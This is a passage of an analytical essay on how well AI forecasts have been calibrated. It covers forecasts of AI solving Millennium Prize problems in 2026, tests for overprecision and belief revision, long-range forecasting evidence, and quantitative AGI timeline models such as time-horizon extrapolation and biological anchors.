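Forecasters are more likely to write an essay about a surprise than about a year that went as expected. The surprises they describe have mostly been underestimates of progress, but not always. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. METR's estimate for GPT-5, the leading model that month, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the opposite surprise a few months later, when two successive rounds of new models beat the author's expectations. The author thought the first round alone could be ordinary variation. The second round and demonstrations of AI completing very large programming tasks were among the main reasons the author changed their mind.

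Scoring every question avoids this selection. When Metaculus analysed all of its AI forecasts, they clearly beat naive baselines. In reply to a claim that its yes-or-no AI forecasts were little better than chance, Metaculus argued that this was true only of a small subset of questions. A forecasting record can therefore depend a lot on which questions someone counts. Beating a baseline does not, however, prove that the forecasts were calibrated.

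Reviewing forecasts before their deadline creates another bias. The best score so far can only rise during the year, so a year-end forecast may prove too low as early as February, but no one can know it was too high until the year ends. An early review can therefore identify underestimates but not overestimates. Cotra's essay and LEAP's comparison in May were both early reviews.

The same was true of another LEAP result. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The score does show that the 2026 median was too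 low, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models solved at most one each and three in total.

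## Were forecasts of AI in mathematics wide enough to include 2026?

Most of the AI forecasts that have resolved looked only a year or two ahead. Mathematics provides a rare longer-range test, because in 2026 AI solved two problems that many forecasters had expected to remain unsolved into the 2030s or beyond. Both were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

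The first result came on 8 September, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, even if the force acting on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof within 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with the strategy behind the proof.

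On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

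Earlier signs were mixed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude failed but improved a related result. By October, AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that at dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked whether a full proof was still several years away. Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

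### The distributions behind the medians

In August and September 2025, the median expert on LEAP's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the median date for the Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus was 2035 just before the proof and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

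We need a forecast's whole distribution to tell whether it was too narrow, and a median nine years too late is not enough. The most complete distribution for the Riemann question dates from July 2025 and appears on the page of a different Metaculus question, *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). The table sets it beside a forecast for the next Millennium problem, listed with *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and one from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The last two rows come from small play-money markets on the site Manifold, both titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, one of which offered wider ranges of dates than the other.

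| Event | Forecast made | Median | Middle half | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | July 2025 | April 2044 | June 2030 to February 2075 | Just under 25% |
| Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | September 2031 | October 2028 to February 2036 | 25 to 50% |
| AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | June 2026 | December 2035 | Before 2030 to August 2045 | 26.5% |
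| AI solves one (five-year ranges) | July 2025 | 2030–2034 | 2025–2029 to 2035–2039 | 31% |
| AI solves one (wider ranges) | July 2025 | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 to 2030–2049 | 55% |

The middle half of the Riemann forecast spanned 45 years but began more than three years after the proof. If we assume that forecasters spread the first 25% of their probability evenly between July 2025 and June 2030, the proof in November 2026 falls at about the 7th percentile. A lognormal curve through the lower quartile and the median puts it at about the 9th. Under either assumption, the proof came just before the 80% interval but inside the 90% interval.

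The forecast for the next Millennium problem was only about seven years wide, a sixth of the width of the 45-year Riemann forecast. Yet if we again spread the early probability evenly, the Navier–Stokes result also falls at about the 7th percentile (the lognormal curve gives 3%). The Riemann forecast's extra width did little to help it include 2026, because 31 of its 45 years came after the median.

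On the question about independent AI solutions, the median forecast was 2035, but forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. A reader who remembered only the median would have had no reason to prepare for one this decade. Metaculus grouped all dates before 2030 together, so we do not know how much of the 26.5% was on 2026. If it was spread evenly, the rest of 2026 had only about 4%. The question requires a journal to publish the proof. That could happen in 2027 or 2028, which the 26.5% also covers. A strict judge might not count the Navier–Stokes proof as independent work, though, because OpenAI's staff passed useful findings between groups of agents.

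Claude's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis left little room for surprise. Mowshowitz reports that, when asked about a 40-day window, Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the hypothesis would be solved and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even a constant yearly chance with a median solution date of 2035 would give about 0.8% for 40 days. Claude later recognized that its main mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

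### Small crowds and old forecasts

These distributions are weaker evidence than their precise dates suggest. In January 2025, 14 people had answered the question about independent AI solutions, and Metaculus showed a median of December 2033 with a 39.3% chance before 2030. By June 2026, the median had moved two years later and the chance before 2030 had fallen by a third, even though AI had become much better at mathematics. Only 17 people had answered by then, so a few new or outdated answers could have caused the change. Many forecasters do not keep their answers up to date, so Mowshowitz thinks their real expectation for the Riemann question was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

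Forecasts on the same platform also contradicted each other. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed to new answers by January 2025 at a probability of 58%, with 182 forecasters. Ten months later, the forecast in the second row of the table implied less than a 25% chance before October 2028. On another question, the November 2025 forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, more than 15 years later than the July forecast. The two Manifold markets differed by 24 percentage points on whether AI would solve a problem before 2030, apparently because of the date ranges they offered.

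Whether forecasters "expected" 2026 therefore depends on which forecast we use. Häggström and Mowshowitz both quote the 2035 median, which makes the failure look worse than the 58% would. Before the event, readers had no obvious way to know which crowd to trust.

### The two-year rule

Some forecasters were not predicting when AI would find a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* allow the institute to consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have then passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it.

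Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he took "solved" to mean declared solved by the institute. For that to happen by the end of 2027, an outlet would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, within months of the survey. He therefore put the probability at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

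The median expert's 10% for 2027 was too high on Mayland's reading, and the events of 2026 don't change that. If a correct proof is enough, 10% was low for something that happened about a year after the survey. The published median probably combines forecasts based on both readings, as happened when LEAP asked about slow and rapid progress.

This can make the forecasters' scores misleading. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", Mayland's 2% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.02², or 0.0004. A forecaster who foresaw a proof in 2026 but overlooked the rule, and so gave 60%, gets a penalty of 0.6², or 0.36. Her score will look like evidence that she overestimated AI progress, even though her error came from overlooking the rule.

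The rule should have had less effect on forecasts for 2030, because a solution published by the end of 2028 could still qualify. But LEAP reports that many panelists with low forecasts thought the rule made both 2027 and 2030 "almost impossible" whatever AI achieved. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, but it has released a conventional write-up that a journal could publish.

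The Riemann proof may take longer. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. The institute says that a computer check alone does not meet its rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). In the case of the Poincaré conjecture, Grigori Perelman's proof was so sketchy that the two-year wait began only in 2007, when other mathematicians published full explanations of it, as Communications of the ACM reported. The institute might therefore not officially recognize AI's 2026 proof as a solution until the 2030s.

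Other forecasts had the same ambiguity. In February 2026, the Manifold market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 75% chance of no proof, but its rules required publication in a prestigious journal. Slow journals cannot explain all of the late forecasts, though. In June, Coinrithm, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed a 42% probability for a simpler Manifold question on whether an AI program would resolve the hypothesis before 2035.

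They also can't explain the disagreement about 2040, when a two-year wait hardly matters. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave forecasts between 30% and 81%. A tenth of the panel gave 95% or more, and another tenth gave 10% or less. Those who gave 10% or less were almost certainly overconfident on either reading, since the institute still has 14 years to accept a proof. Panelists with low forecasts argued that the problems needed deep new concepts, that the current kind of AI could not produce them, and that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The Navier–Stokes solution came from a different company about two months after the end of that period.

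### The market's reaction

The proof changed forecasts for another Millennium problem, P versus NP, which is roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week, the probability that someone would resolve it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a real-money market on the exchange Kalshi.

Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but objects mainly to the shape of the new forecast. The market gave a 16% chance of a verified answer before 2027, 37 days away, which Mowshowitz considers too high. To Mowshowitz, the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seem too low. Mowshowitz has no strong opinion about the new figure for 2028 but thinks the old 5% was too low.

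A tenfold rise can be rational. By Bayes' rule, it makes sense if a Riemann proof in November 2026 was ten times as likely in worlds where P versus NP is solved before 2028 as it was overall. This requires traders to have given such an early proof at most a 10% chance, since no probability can exceed 100%. That is plausible, because LEAP's superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams. But if a single piece of news can multiply a probability by ten, the old price should have come with a warning that it depended heavily on one uncertain assumption about AI, and the new price probably should too.

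### How much can one surprise show?

Suppose a group of forecasters is equally likely to be calibrated or overprecise. If they are calibrated, an event comes before their 80% interval 10% of the time. If they are overprecise and their intervals contain the truth only half the time, with misses split evenly, it comes early 25% of the time. An early event is therefore 2.5 times as likely if they are overprecise. Seeing one raises the probability of overprecision from 50% to about 71%, which is useful evidence but far from decisive. The second result adds little, because both came from the same burst of progress in AI mathematics. A bias toward late dates would also explain the evidence as well as overprecision does.

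We may also be examining this case only because it was dramatic. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, which generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. OpenAI also tried all the open Millennium problems in September and announced a solution to only one. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Because people chose this target in advance, the selection is less serious than it would be for an obscure problem.

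The lesson is harder to apply to AGI. A proof can come early because AI improved faster than expected or because the problem was easier than it looked. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, the hypothesis was close to being proved without AI. In a reply quoted by Häggström, Nate Soares accepts that the problem may have been easier than expected but says that finding much more efficient AI algorithms could be too. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

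I think this case justifies putting somewhat more probability on early dates for AI research, where a computer can often check the work, as it can in mathematics. It gives less reason to do so for AGI, which also requires skills that are harder to test. Both results came early, so they are no reason to move the late end of anyone's range.

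## Can calibration be checked when AGI and catastrophe questions have not resolved?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's date directly until AGI arrives, but there is indirect evidence about calibration. Psychologists know a good deal about how forecasters become calibrated, and the way a forecaster revises her estimates can show that they are flawed before the question resolves.

### How feedback produces calibration

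Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. She can then lower similar forecasts to 50% without knowing why they were too high.

The same check works for ranges. If her 80% ranges contain the answer only half the time, she will probably notice after about 20 of them. A calibrated forecaster would get 12 or fewer hits out of 20 only about 3% of the time, while someone with a true hit rate of 50% would do so 87% of the time. Twenty forecasts take about three weeks at one a day, five years at one a quarter, and 200 years for someone who forecasts ten years ahead and waits for each answer before making the next forecast.

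In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when we should trust an expert's intuition. Although Kahneman was known for studying experts' mistakes and Klein for studying their successes, they agreed on two conditions. What the expert can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, can recognize that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it.

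This skill does not spread easily to neighbouring tasks. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones, which encourages overconfidence about the long term. An expert's confidence does not show whether she is right, because it often reflects how consistent her evidence is rather than how good it is.

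They were writing about intuition, whereas many AI forecasters use explicit models. But someone still has to choose a model's inputs and decide how far to trust it, and nobody has had feedback on those judgements either.

AGI clearly fails the feedback condition, because it will arrive only once. It may partly meet the condition about stable relationships, since computing power and benchmark scores have followed fairly regular trends, but nobody has seen how those trends relate to AGI. Extinction forecasts are harder to check. A forecaster who expected extinction would not be around to learn that she was right, and she would learn little from survival. If one person gives a 10% chance of extinction this century and another gives 1%, survival is only 1.1 times as likely under the 1% estimate.

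Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had a gift for guessing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his guesses by feeling their tongues, and infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasts can also influence what they predict, since optimistic forecasts attract money and talent that may speed up development. Conversely, if a warning led to precautions that prevented a catastrophe, the person who gave it would seem to have exaggerated the risk.

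### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

There is little good evidence on long-range forecasts of any kind. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that an experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, so most arguments on the subject rely on a few famous successes or failures. Many old forecasts are too vague to score.

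In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table shows the average probabilities for the 25-year period.

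| Topic | How often it happened | Specialists, when it happened | Specialists, when it didn't | Others, when it happened | Others, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New declared nuclear power | 12% | 72% | 9% | 52% | 13% |
| Border change or secession | 23% | 37% | 14% | 41% | 14% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones 25 years ahead, and did so better than the other forecasters, but specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Kahneman and Klein had concluded from Tetlock's earlier work that long-term political forecasting was impossible, which now looks too strong.

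The forecasters were also quite well calibrated. Across all periods, the typical gap between their stated probabilities and how often the events happened was about five percentage points. However, 65% of their answers were zero, partly because the scale went up in steps of ten points and they had to round very small probabilities down. Much of the good calibration therefore comes from easy cases. The 25-year proliferation result also depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

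Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics that change slowly, and say they posed easy questions in a calm period of history. AI is changing faster than those topics. Their study is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it looks 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show how wide a range of AGI dates should be.

One of their questions is closer to an AI catastrophe. In 1997 they asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave 11% for the next 25 years and the others gave 18%. No one used one, so the specialists have the better scores so far. But for the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate did not narrow the long-range estimate.

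The specialists' better scores also depend on there having been no nuclear war before 2007. They had given it a lower probability than everyone else, so they would have scored worse if it had happened. Nobody can tell whether the specialists were right or the world was lucky. Even if the true risk was 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years was 28%.

### Old predictions of AGI

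Predictions of AGI itself have a poor reputation, largely because of Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 such predictions. According to Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked.

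The data are weak. Sarma and colleagues caution that the 15-to-25-year pattern comes from a limited dataset and that most historical predictions were informal, with vague targets. Anyone who turns such remarks into numbers has to decide what the speaker meant by AI and which year they had in mind. With only 95 predictions, those decisions could easily create or hide a difference between experts and non-experts.

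The pattern also does not prove that forecasters were irrational. Suppose someone believes that AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Her median will be 20 years away today and, if AGI has not arrived, still 20 years away a decade from now. These forecasts are coherent, but her 80% interval has to run from about 3 to 66 years ahead. If she gave an 80% interval of 15 to 25 years every time, she would be badly overprecise.

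### Does short-range skill transfer?

Sarma and colleagues give several reasons for caution about relying on whoever has done best on questions about the next year or two. A benchmark question has a precise target and a near deadline, while a question about AGI has neither, so someone can be well calibrated on benchmarks and badly calibrated on AGI. AI researchers usually have little practice at forecasting, superforecasters lack knowledge of the field, and there is no data on whether practice or knowledge matters more for AGI.

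In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, more accurate forecasters did not lean toward higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's minds through discussion over four months.

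With a correlation of zero, neither side can cite its short-range record as proof that its long-range forecasts are right. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions, since nobody knows which long-range answers are right. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and the results should show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight.

### How much should a forecaster change her mind?

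If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 but expects to say 60% next year, she should already be saying more than 40%. A coherent forecaster can expect her estimate to change, but she should expect the changes to average out to zero.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that this also limits how much she should expect her probability to move. They measure her uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability, so it is 0.25 when she says 50% and zero when she is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. A coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

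We can adapt their example of two coin tosses. Suppose AGI will arrive by 2040 if and only if two independent advances both happen. Each has a 50% chance, and the forecaster learns about one in 2030 and the other in 2035. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

| What happens | Chance | Her probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advances | 25% | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
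| Only the 2030 advance | 25% | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| No advance in 2030 | 50% | 25% → 0% | 0.0625 |

Her average movement, weighted by probability, is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty. In any single case, she may move more or less.

For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that total movement should exceed 2.07 at most 5% of the time. Six swings between 20% and 80% would exceed that. They also examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been.

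The test is poor at catching a steady drift. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 100% in five equal steps has a total movement of only 0.05. The total distance is a better check for drift. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of reaching 50%, however many steps she takes. If the chance were any higher, the average of her future estimates would be above 10%, so she should have started higher.

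### Dates need a width

For a date, variance takes the place of *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a forecaster's mean date for AGI is 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years. Her variance is 400, so if she will eventually learn the date, the squares of her future revisions should sum to about 400 on average. A revision that moves her mean 13 years earlier contributes 169 to that sum, which is unremarkable. If her standard deviation were only five years, the expected sum would be 25, and her mean would have at most a 15% chance of ever moving 13 years from where it started. The same revision can therefore be ordinary learning or a sign of overprecision, depending on the standard deviation she stated beforehand.

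The table applies this idea to three well-known shifts. The result is about means, but published forecasts usually give medians, so we can check where each new median fell within the old forecast instead of adding up squares.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median | Shift | Cut in waiting time | Place in the earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) | 13 years | 37% | About 38th percentile |
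| AI researchers, FAOL | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) | 48 years | 35% | About 39th percentile |
| Metaculus, AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) | About 37 years | 86% | About 17th percentile |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the 2022 survey curves had the same proportions as the 2023 ones and that waiting times follow a lognormal curve. The Metaculus figure is only an illustration because it uses the shape of the HLMI curve.

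Neither survey shift looks suspicious. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes the combined forecasts from both years as having 80% intervals that run from years to centuries. Both groups cut the remaining time by just over a third, although the shift was 48 years for full automation and 13 years for HLMI. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which is a good reason for many people to change their minds at once.

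Different people answered each survey, so some of the shift could come from who took part. Their disagreement also widened the combined curves, which makes a large shift easier to reconcile with the earlier forecast. This would not help a researcher who had given an 80% interval of 2055 to 2065 in 2022 and then moved to 2047 with the average, because 2047 is outside that interval.

Metaculus moved much further. Ord cites an 80,000 Hours chart in which its average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 in five years. Some of that is time passing, but the date itself moved nearly four decades earlier, using the medians that Sarma and colleagues give. The new median was inside the 2020 forecast's 80% interval if that forecast was as wide, in proportion, as the HLMI curve, but at about the 3rd percentile if it was half as wide. Whether the 2020 forecast was too narrow therefore depends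 on the range that Metaculus displayed that year, which people who quote the fall rarely mention.

The Metaculus crowd has also changed, as new forecasters have joined and others have stopped updating. Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many other definitions, but that cannot explain the fall unless forecasters began to interpret the criteria differently.

### Repeated moves in one direction

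A single large revision can be the right response to surprising evidence, but repeated revisions in the same direction are harder to defend, because after the first few the forecaster should have allowed for more.

Whether repeated revisions in one direction suggest a problem with a forecast depends on the direction. A forecaster who gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year moves her median one year later every year that it fails to arrive. Her forecasts are still coherent, because a small chance of a very large move earlier balances those small delays. That explanation does not apply to repeated large moves earlier, like those on Metaculus.

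Overprecision can cause this kind of drift. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI around 2060, but one has a standard deviation of 10 years and the other has 20. Both see evidence that points to 2035, with a standard deviation of 20 years. If the forecasts and the evidence's error are normally distributed, each forecaster moves toward 2035 by a fraction equal to her variance divided by the sum of her variance and the evidence's. The confident forecaster moves a fifth of the way, to 2055, while the cautious one moves halfway, to 2047 or 2048. After two more equally strong pieces of evidence for 2035, the confident forecaster has only reached 2049.

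*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If recent AI progress is strong evidence, we should expect forecasters to keep moving their timelines earlier for a while. But repeated revisions in the same direction about a single event are only one case, and a calibrated crowd could have made them through bad luck.

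Some individuals look better than the crowd. Kokotajlo's recent moves, first later and then earlier, were small compared with his 80% interval.

The cleanest data come from asking the same people the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given how unsure the respondents were. In the latest survey, experts put 35% of their probability on levels 9 and 10 and 30% on level 7 or below.

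A forecaster can pass the revision test without being calibrated. Someone who ignores all evidence and says 50% until the question resolves will pass it.

### Substitutes for an outcome

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The results can show who is overprecise about AI progress and in which direction they tend to err. Some milestone questions are about dates, so they resemble AGI forecasts more closely than questions about benchmark scores do. For example, LEAP participants forecast when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

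Milestones cannot show how progress on software relates to AGI. Two people could agree about every milestone until 2030 and still forecast AGI decades apart. They would learn more if they also said in advance how each milestone would change their AGI forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. She says this would rise to 70% if AI could complete multi-week software projects by 2028, and fall to 40% if it could not. For these numbers to be consistent, she must give the milestone a one in three chance. If it happens and she stays at 50%, she needs to explain what other evidence offset it.

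Another approach is to let people decide later whether AGI has arrived. LEAP's AGI question does this, as does an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If Bostrom says yes, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one, so we will probably learn very little from the question.

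The drawback, as with LEAP's votes on scenarios, is that forecasters are partly predicting how the judges will decide. If a panel's idea of AGI becomes stricter as AI improves, a forecaster who was right about the technology will seem to have predicted AGI too early. This method also requires waiting, and it cannot work for extinction.

Reciprocal scoring makes it possible to score forecasts before a question resolves. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each person's score depends on how closely she predicts the other group's median. If she thinks the others are careful and have the same evidence, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. This gives her a reason to think hard about a question that may never resolve, and it can expose people who have missed an important argument.

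It cannot expose a mistake that both groups share. If both settle on a 3% chance of catastrophe and the real risk is 20%, forecasters who say 3% will get excellent scores, while anyone with a good but unusual reason to say 20% will get a bad one.

Reciprocal scoring is even less useful for checking the width of a range. A forecaster might be nearly sure that the other group's median date for AGI will fall between 2045 and 2050 and still have very little idea when AGI will arrive. The organizers could also ask her to predict the other group's 10th and 90th percentiles, but her score would only measure whether the two groups agree about how uncertain to be.

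## What do quantitative timeline models leave out of their ranges?

Forecasters with no outcomes to learn from can still calculate a range instead of relying on intuition. They write equations that link things they can measure, such as computing power or time horizons, to the date of a milestone. They rarely know the exact inputs, so they give each one a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. If a tenth of the runs reach the milestone before 2028 and a tenth reach it after 2045 or never, the 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2045.

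Every run uses the same equations, so the interval covers uncertainty about the input values (parameter uncertainty) but not about whether the equations are right and whether their target is the one that matters (structural uncertainty). For example, if the growth curve has the wrong shape, sampling ten thousand growth rates will not correct it.

### From a three-hour task to a month-long one

In May 2026 METR put the 80% time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Suppose a forecaster believes AI will be able to automate programming once the horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon has to grow 54-fold, or 5.75 doublings. Greenblatt's estimates of the doubling time run from 135 to 210 days, so the forecaster allows 4 to 7 months per doubling and expects to wait 23 to 40 months.

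If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take *T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. For 5.75 doublings, this is 4.5*T* instead of 5.75*T*. If month-long tasks are not enough and the AI needs a horizon 100 times longer, that adds another 6.6 doublings.

| Growth | Target | Wait if (first) doubling takes 4 months | Wait if it takes 7 months |
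|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doublings | 167 hours | 23 months | 40 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 167 hours | 18 months | 32 months |
| Steady doublings | 16,700 hours | 50 months | 87 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 16,700 hours | 29 months | 51 months |

The full range is 18 to 87 months, about four times as wide as the forecaster's first range. Running her original model more times would not have produced this wider range.

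Cotra's inputs may also be less certain than she thinks. By November METR was finding that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, which shortens the wait to 21 months, just before her range begins. The starting horizon is uncertain too, since the 95% confidence interval she quotes for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, or 15 to 25 months of progress.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's model, from 2020, was the most influential early timeline model. She forecast transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model estimates how much computation training such a system would take, and when someone will be able to afford it, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

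Nobody knew the training requirement, so Cotra estimated it from biology in several ways, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Another was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which is many powers of ten larger. A third used the size of the human genome. The rest were based on a hypothetical neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain, and they differed in how much experience the network needs for each lesson. Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement, giving most of the weight to the neural-network ones, and combined them into one distribution.

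She was therefore already averaging over several structures, and her range was wide. The model gave an 8% chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, so its 80% interval started soon after 2030 and ended after 2100. In 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. A straight line between the published points puts 2040 at about the 27th percentile of the 2020 forecast, so her new median was well within her original range.

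Cotra's anchors still shared most of her model. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an exercise that kept her distribution for the training requirement but replaced some of her other inputs with superforecasters' median forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
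| Superforecasters' | 3% | 20% | 61% | About 2080 |

Changing only the inputs moved the median by about 30 years. But Hadshar warns that the second row does not show what the superforecasters believed. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.8% when the organizers asked them directly. The direct question used a stricter definition, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, which may explain much of the gap. Some of them may also have rejected the model's structure. Their direct answers were not very stable, since they gave the same growth threshold only a 3% chance by 2100, even though that deadline allows 30 more years.

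Accounting for what a model omits can narrow its range as well as widen it. Cotra thought her model gave too high a probability of transformative AI in the first few years, because building data sets and infrastructure takes time even when computation is affordable. She thought it gave too low a probability of transformative AI arriving within several decades, because by then researchers would probably have found another way to build it. Both corrections move probability towards the middle of the distribution, which narrows the range.

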